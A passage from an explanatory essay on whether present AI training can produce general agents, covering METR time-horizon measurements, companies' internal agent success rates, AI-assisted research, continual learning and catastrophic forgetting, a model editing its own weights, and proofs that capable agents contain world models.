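| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, by running tests | Yes, by copying the program |
| Ordering goods online | Yes | Only on a replica of the site |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Judging a philosophical argument | No | Yes |

Dwarkesh accepts that progress on computer use has been slow for other reasons too, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining. He also expects progress to speed up once agents can code the replicas themselves. The objection is much stronger for court cases, elections and new businesses, where the result comes late and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed.

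AI agents were still unreliable at everyday computer work in late 2026. ShellBench, a benchmark built from millions of real interactions with agents, tests them on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026) reports that even the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across the models, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. That looks more like a failure of attention or common sense than of using the software, so training on a better replica of a calendar might not fix it.

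Whether grindability limits the whole project depends on how well skills transfer from one kind of work to another. A company doesn't need to simulate elections if an agent trained on code and office work can reason well about them. Dwarkesh calls this an open empirical question. His evidence against strong transfer is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short inputs may do worse when users give it long ones. Dwarkesh admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since handling a longer input is a narrower problem than learning a new kind of work.

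To measure transfer cleanly, researchers would train a copy of a model on mathematics and code alone, then compare it with the original on something like law or negotiation. Outsiders can't make that comparison with commercial models, because they don't know everything that went into the training. They can still check whether the models' skill at hard-to-check work is keeping up with their skill at checkable work.

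### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of agents' progress. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is:

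$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β (unrelated to the β in the scaling law) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

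In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% bar doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. He also points out that the chart covers only software tasks.

Horizons have still grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a human work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

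The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of companies' computing budgets, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total budget. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, but the predicted period lasts until the end of 2027.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". The estimates also depend on which tasks are chosen. When METR (2026) changed the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, one for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%,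 and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, which companies deliberately train for.

Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes are rarely costly. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, because progress from four minutes to a work week on any fixed kind of task is a real gain, even if it doesn't show how agents would do at other kinds.

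METR has since tried to fill that gap with a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some of the tasks were much longer than earlier ones and some depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

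These results are what one would expect if training on checkable tasks transfers only partly, but they don't prove that it does. People also find it hard to design a useful evaluation, and a model can improve at judgement and still fail. Scores for several generations of models on the same judgement tasks would be more informative than one set of failures.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their own researchers' work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that these figures undermine the benchmarks. He finds that agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI,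 which are 41 and 33 times as long.

Those ratios exaggerate the conflict. Naam derived the six and nine hours from a rule of thumb, not from METR measurements. The rule links time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The two sides also measure human time differently. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. An expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing the ratios by ten still leaves a large gap of three or four times.

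The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The other two are rough estimates made by fitting the type of curve METR uses to those figures, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
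| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's trend. At 80%, it barely changed. The bottom row extrapolates well beyond the data, so it could easily be wrong, but its October figure is close to Naam's, which he reached by his own method. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long jobs but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

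The disagreement between benchmark and workplace is therefore mostly about reliability. At 50% reliability, the two kinds of evidence nearly agree. A METR work week, divided by ten to adjust for an expert's speed, is about four hours, compared with the 2 hours 20 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Naam's gap appears mainly at 80%, which is already a low standard for an unsupervised agent.

OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses, since they rely on the company's own estimates of how long each task is and whether the agent succeeded. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers have learned what agents are good at, success rates would rise even if the models had not improved.

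Success rates by type of work also didn't simply track how easy the work was to check. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Code is easier to check than communication, yet agents did worse at it. The coding jobs may have been longer or harder, or mistakes in a message may be easier to miss.

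### Could agents find the missing idea themselves?

Present training could also be enough indirectly. Even if a general agent requires a breakthrough, agents trained by present methods might make that breakthrough or help people make it sooner.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found some support for this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and said it was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

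Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The estimate of double speed also comes from easily checked tasks, so it may be weak evidence of progress on the abilities in dispute.

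AI can speed up research without supplying original ideas. Anthropic's staff told METR that their work advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

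METR ran a more controlled test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. When people do the work, each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour. The contest's maintainer thought most of the AI ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

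A computer can check the speedrun and an agent can repeat it as often as its budget allows, so neither of Dwarkesh's barriers explains the small gains. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. For now, agents look more useful for carrying out research than for redirecting it. That could still bring a breakthrough closer, because two of the contest's most active human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and agents can reduce the time researchers lose to such failures.

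### What researchers expect

The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. The survey asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, as Landymore paraphrases it in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. Seventy-six percent called this unlikely or very unlikely. That percentage may be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body.

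The survey appeared in March 2025, when reasoning models were only months old and before most of the gains described above. It is hard to know whether respondents counted reinforcement learning as a "current approach" or thought only of bigger pretraining runs. Those who thought only of pretraining have a good case, but their answer has little bearing on whether more of today's training, which includes reinforcement learning, would be enough.

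In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. AI reasoning has since improved greatly without that. Marcus thinks symbolic tools such as code interpreters probably account for much of the recent progress, but few people would describe today's agents as half symbolic.

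The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the AAAI panel itself identified: long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar list in a January 2025 interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*: reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific conjectures as well as prove them. He later added continual learning and world models.

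A year after that interview, he told an audience in Davos that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI". He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through systems built exactly like today's, so that figure is not his estimate of the chance that scaling alone will be enough.

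Hassabis sets a high bar by requiring AGI to have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Reasoning and planning stayed on his list through a year of rapid improvement in both. He also wants consistent performance across all tasks, and OpenAI's flat 80% horizon suggests this complaint is fair. Inventing conjectures seems the hardest item to judge. According to Rodriguez, AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, but people had posed the problem.

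Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is also sceptical of scale alone. He told Dwarkesh in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. Yann LeCun goes further. According to Kahn, LeCun thinks that training language models, or training on text alone, will never produce human-level intelligence, because such systems can't predict the consequences of their actions in the real world.

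All of these people have a commercial interest in their answers. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models, Sutskever's company needs investors who believe in research, and Hassabis and Amodei run companies that sell language models. Hassabis's doubts are perhaps the most significant, because they go against his company's sales pitch.

Amodei is the most optimistic of the four. He told the same Davos meeting in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He could be right about the method even if his dates are wrong, but the first prediction can be checked in January 2027. In October 2026, METR found that researchers at his company were still using its models mainly as assistants.

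## Does a general agent have to keep learning after it is deployed?

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment without losing earlier ones. Hassabis and the AAAI panel list it among the abilities AI lacks. A company normally fixes a model's weights before release, so users' corrections don't change them. Andrew Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that a model that helped someone write a paper won't remember doing so in a later conversation unless it kept notes.

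### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers freeze the weights mainly because continuing to train a finished network usually works badly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that new data tend to change the network either too much or too little. When developers have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

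Freezing the weights also makes a model safer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training. Testing would also be harder, because many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single fixed model, as Chan warns in the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

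### How new training overwrites old

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts how many minutes late a delivery will be:

$$\text{delay} = w_1 \times \text{rain} + w_2 \times \text{rush hour}$$

The rain input is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, and the rush-hour input is 1 during rush hour and 0 otherwise. After each delivery, training changes each weight by half the error times that weight's input.

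At first, every delivery happens during a rainy rush hour and arrives 20 minutes late. Both weights start at 0, so the error is 20 and each weight rises by 10. The network now predicts 20, which is correct. Then the company delivers only on rainy days outside rush hour, when the delay is 2 minutes. The network predicts 10, so the error is −8 and the rain weight falls by 4. The rush-hour weight doesn't move, because its input is 0. After many such deliveries, the rain weight settles at 2.

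| Stage | Rain weight | Rush-hour weight | Prediction for rainy rush hour (truth: 20) | Prediction for rain only (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the rush-hour deliveries | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After one delivery outside rush hour | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| After many deliveries outside rush hour | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| If training had mixed both kinds | 2 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

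The network now gets rainy rush hours wrong by 8 minutes, although nothing about them has changed. It could fit both tasks perfectly with weights of 2 and 18, but training on the second task alone can't reach those weights because each update only corrects the error on the current delivery.

Language models have billions of weights, many of which serve many tasks at once, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

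### Losing the ability to learn

A network that loses plasticity becomes less able to learn anything new. This is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new, such as French, makes the network lose something it already knew, such as Spanish.

Dohare and colleagues showed this with a long series of easy tasks. In each, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 600 examples of each, then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network (a much simpler model), or worse.

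A simulated ant-like robot showed the same decline. It learned to walk by a standard reinforcement-learning method that companies have also used to tune language models on human feedback. The team changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and after the first change the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and by 20 million it was failing every attempt. Most of the network's units (its small calculating elements) had gone dormant, producing almost no output.

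The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of the least useful units. It keeps a running score u for each unit:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's current output and the w_k are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. At long intervals, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't initially change the network's output. This also gives the new unit a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

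This fully prevented the loss of plasticity in a test where a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time. A network given ordinary training ended 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. The robot also kept improving throughout 50 million steps, although its training also included a small penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random element. Their results don't quite support this, because the penalty on large weights involves no randomness and kept networks improving over at least 5,000 picture tasks when used alone. The penalty did less well with the robot. The networks tested were far smaller than a language model, because a systematic study of networks that large would have been too expensive.

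The experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic forgetting. In the picture tasks, the team tested each network only on its current pair, and in the 100-image test, the team kept training the network on the old images. An agent that learned on the job for years would have to avoid both problems.

### Can an agent do a job without learning on it?

Dwarkesh makes the best-known argument for continual learning in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that a job involves a hundred things a day that require judgement and context learned at work. These tasks differ between people, and from one day to the next for the same person, so a company can't automate even one job by training a fixed set of skills into a model beforehand. An agent has to learn the rest on the job and retain it, or it will never do the job better than a new hire.

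The weak point in the argument for continual learning is the assumption that an agent loses whatever isn't stored in its weights. It could keep the information in a very long input or in written notes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, thinks further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more modestly that models without continual learning would still transform the world, which could be true even if they never became general agents.

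Notes work well for anything people can put into words, such as a client's preferences, the steps for closing the monthly accounts, or a warning about a faulty database. They also have advantages over weights. A manager can read and correct them, a thousand copies of an agent can share them at once, and they still work when the company switches to a new model.

Written notes are a poor way to store skills that people can't put into words. Dwarkesh compares using them to teaching the saxophone by having a student try the instrument for the first time, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student, who has never played either. The analogy slightly understates what language models can do, since they start work already able to write, code and plan. Much of what an office agent has to learn is also names, rules and preferences, which can be written down. But experienced workers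 also know things like when a supplier is bluffing, which they may have learned from hundreds of cases without being able to explain it.

Agents also have to recognise when a note matters. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes and long inputs will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But it also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 treats a note at the start of its input as important even when the note is irrelevant. Claude ignored the same note. Kimi's mistake looks like an ordinary weakness that better training can fix.

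### What a long memory costs

An agent could avoid choosing what to write down by keeping everything in its input, but this takes a lot of memory. Dwarkesh calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes of working data per input token. Its weights store an average of 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less.

At 320 kilobytes per token, an input of 2 million tokens would take up 640 gigabytes, more than four times as much as the model's weights. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept an input of that length, which is about 25 novels' worth of text. All users share the same weights, but each user with an input that long would need a separate 640 gigabytes. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so an agent that watched a screen for 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of work, would need 320 terabytes.

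Newer designs store less per token, and a written summary takes almost no space, but a summary helps only if it includes whatever turns out to matter later. Storing six months of experience word for word seems impractical for most jobs in the near future, so the realistic choice is between keeping selective notes and updating the weights.

### Notes against weights, on invented events

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Such tests usually rely on either real news, which soon gets into the training data of newer models, or false facts, which contradict other facts in a model's training data. For example, if the false fact is that the United Kingdom has moved to Oceania, questions about European football stop making sense.

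The team, led from Georgia Tech, therefore built ParallelEvents, a benchmark of fictional elections, typhoons, World Cups and other events set between 2030 and 2035. Language models generated the events, and human reviewers checked them for consistency, editing about 35% of the people, places and other entities involved. In the main test, models had to learn 542 new facts about 29 events and answer 1,314 questions.

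Synapse, the team's method for putting the facts into the model's weights, has two stages. First, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and the model trains to predict their text. Second, the model trains on questions, each paired with a good answer and a bad one that is outdated, invented or a needless refusal. For questions with no known answer, the model learns to respond that the answer is unknown.

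With Synapse, three small models answered an average of about 73% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the best methods that put the facts in the input. When the facts were in their input, models got 91% of simple recall questions right but only 33% of questions about an event's consequences. With Synapse, they did much better on consequences but worse on exact figures, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten relevant facts to the input of a Synapse model gave the best results overall.

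This is fairly strong evidence that the methods complement each other, but weaker evidence against notes. The models had 4 to 8 billion weights and often refused to answer questions about consequences even though they had the facts. A leading model would probably reason better about its input.

The new training also caused forgetting. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFBench, which tests instruction following.

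| Model and test | Before | Trained on events only | Events mixed with general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 44.5 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | 22.8 | 14.0 | 24.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, MMLU-Pro | 40.9 | 35.5 | 37.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFBench | 30.3 | 24.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 38.9 | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IFBench | 22.1 | 11.6 | 20.4 |

Mixing in general data recovered most of the loss in the Llama model and less of it in the other two. This works for the same reason that mixing both kinds of delivery worked in the earlier example. Performance fell most in subjects the new data barely covered, such as mathematics and chemistry.

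Synapse is still a long way from learning on the job. For 542 facts, it used about 235,000 words of articles and 28,000 training questions, which is roughly 430 words and 52 questions per fact. A new employee usually needs to hear a fact only once or twice. Zheng and colleagues also inserted all the facts in one batch, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that learned a few new facts every day for a year.

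### Routes to lasting change

Companies already rely on periodic retraining. It handles forgetting well, because developers can train on old and new data together, and it lets every user benefit from general improvements. But it is slow, and it can't teach one shared model how each customer's office works. Dwarkesh estimates that an AI company uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

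Another approach gives the model a separate memory that learns quickly, as the human brain seems to do. The hippocampus stores new memories fast, in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, runs a small network next to a large frozen one. As Transformer describes it, the small network changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, so new information can't damage the main model.

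Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each set takes up about as much space as a short phone video, so a company could keep one for each customer. LoRA suits small adjustments better than large changes in skill. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA or with a method that trains only one layer answered an average of 12% of the questions about the invented events.

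Developers can also update a model's weights while people use it, and this already works for narrow tasks. The coding tool Cursor has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones users accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day. The model needs that much data, and can pool it because every user is teaching it the same skill. Dwarkesh knows of no successful product that learns different things for different users, since one person's work provides too little data.

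Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning in another narrow case, using five years of maintenance data from Bosch. The company kept introducing new product configurations, 25 in all, and its machines produced too much data to store and retrain on. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training or a separate model for each configuration. Forgetting is therefore manageable when the task stays much the same and only the product changes, but a general agent would also have to learn new kinds of task.

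For general agents, self-distillation looks more promising. After a long session, a company would train the model to predict, without the session in its input, what it predicts with the whole session there. If a user spent a week explaining a firm's accounts, the updated model should handle the next invoice as if that week's session were still in its input. Dwarkesh explains that this method needs no outside check of success and gives feedback on every token. It also tends to change only what matters for the work, so it should cause less forgetting than training on a transcript. He suggests that models might also practise in simulations they build themselves, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative.

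Start-ups are working on the problem too. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram argues that models lack an understanding of new and changing contexts more than they lack raw intelligence. She wants to put the context of a particular job into the model's weights. Her account describes her company's aims and isn't evidence that the method works.

### A model that edits its own weights

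All of these methods change weights by gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure of many small corrections. A model could instead write new weights directly, based on recent data about its performance. Fan, He and colleagues tried this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (preprint, 19 November 2026).

Researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. In each session, the model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. The software blocked all ordinary training. The model then saw the result of one test on problems it hadn't been able to use, and chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

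The original model solved 57.2% of 490 held-out problems. The eight sessions went as follows.

| Session | Outcome | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed a setting in 7 layers | 57.8% (within the margin of error) |
| 2 | Reversed and amplified one pattern in the last layer | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew its edit after the final test | – |
| 8 | Changed the same setting as in session 1, by less, in 48 layers | 63.8% |

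Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gains in sessions 2 and 8, since each problem had eight attempts. The smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, while those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise that broke them. The 9-billion-weight model's score fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues' claim that the model "keeps getting better" over consecutive sessions is misleading, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Session 8 therefore built on nothing from session 2. The three submitted edits happened to be each better than the last, which would occur one time in six with independent attempts that differ only in their random seeds.

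The model also didn't learn any new mathematics. Its main fault was often reasoning until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after finding the answer. In one case, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit in session 8 reduced the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%. That 7.5-point fall could account for the whole 6.6-point gain in accuracy.

Continual learning would require the model to learn something new from its work, retain it, and add to it later without losing other abilities. In this experiment, a model adjusted itself only once, to fix a known fault, using problems with answer keys. But the experiment does show that a fairly small model can find such a fault, test a repair and reject most of its bad ideas. A system that changed its own weights while deployed would need those checks, and Fan and colleagues also want a person to approve each new version.

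### Sutton's case for starting again

Rich Sutton thinks the field shouldn't try to add continual learning to language models at all. He helped pioneer reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award and co-wrote the plasticity study. Dwarkesh interviewed him and summarises his view in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton argues that language models won't learn on the job however large they get, so AI needs a new architecture. An agent built on it would learn as it goes, like an animal, with no special training phase.

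Rich Sutton's main reason for thinking that a general agent has to keep learning is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

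Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design, which includes a world model and planning. Every part learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far one update can move the weight, and the agent learns the step sizes too. In the delivery example, a tiny step size would have protected the rain weight from the second task, but it would also have made that task slower to learn. The agent would therefore have to discover which weights it can safely change.

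The big world hypothesis is plausible, and it is a good reason not to expect any fixed training set to be enough. But it doesn't show that an agent has to keep updating its weights. An agent that rewrites its notes every day also updates its picture of the world, though probably less deeply.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't show this, because they measured plasticity and not the retention of old skills. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", yet Synapse used synthetic articles to teach models about the consequences of new events. Sutton and Javed could reply that the events were invented too, so the experiment doesn't show that synthetic data can teach a model about the real world. Sutton's criticism of methods that keep old data and mix them with the new is better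 supported. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which he wrote with Dohare and colleagues, calls using these methods an admission that standard deep learning doesn't work. Having to keep old data is at least a serious practical limit, as Bosch's unmanageable quantities of data show.

### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei had earlier said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked.

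By late November 2026, the prediction looked likely to fail. In June, Dwarkesh was still calling learning on the job the next big breakthrough, and in November, Fan and colleagues still described language models as trained once and then frozen. The year's results are either narrow, like Bosch's, or one-off changes, like Synapse and the self-editing model. A company could have a better, unreleased method, but none of this public work shows a general agent building up lasting skills on the job.

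Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so he could argue that notes and long inputs have solved enough of the problem to count. That would be reasonable for many office tasks, but notes and long inputs wouldn't meet the standard of the human profile used by Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat a very long input as a way of covering up a missing memory.

Dwarkesh has described a possible solution by the end of 2027. An agent would work with someone for a full week, and the person would then rate the week with a thumbs up or down. If the rating was positive, the underlying model would absorb what the agent had learned, and the next week's work would start from there.

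## Does a general agent need a model of the world?

A world model is an agent's internal model for predicting how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Someone who knows that a glass breaks when it hits tiles doesn't have to drop one to find out. LeCun and Hassabis both list world models among the things AI lacks. The term is loose. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for predictive models of how a system changes, learned simulators, and models that generate future observations and actions together.

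World models are a missing breakthrough only if general agents need them and present training doesn't produce them. A mathematical proof supports the first claim under certain conditions. The evidence on the second is mixed.

### A proof that capable agents contain a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can do without a model of the world because the world is its own best model, and the agent can just look at it. Many successful agents since then have been "model-free", meaning that they learned which actions work without being trained to predict the results. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues asked whether this approach could ever lead to a general agent.

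The proof assumes a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action has a given result never changes. The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.

The agent must also achieve many goals well. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

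Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from such an agent's choices alone, without looking at its weights. A simple example is a world with two states, in which a door is either open or closed and the agent can push or pull it. Pulling always leaves the door closed. Pushing a closed door opens it only 70% of the time, because it sticks. The observer wants to find this probability from the agent's choices.

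The observer offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both involve pushing the closed door ten times and pulling it shut whenever it opens. The agent achieves the first goal if the door opens at most k times, and the second if it opens more than k times. It commits to the first goal by pushing the door or to the second by pulling it, and this initial move doesn't count towards the ten pushes. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k.

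| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Perfect agent's opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

A perfect agent switches goals at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10, or 70%. The estimate would also be 70% if the true probability were 73%, because ten pushes only allow estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. An agent with a δ of 0.2 must also switch at 7, because choosing the worse goal at 6 or 7 would lower its chance of success by more than δ allows. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 60%, 70% or 80%.

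In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, the error is at most:

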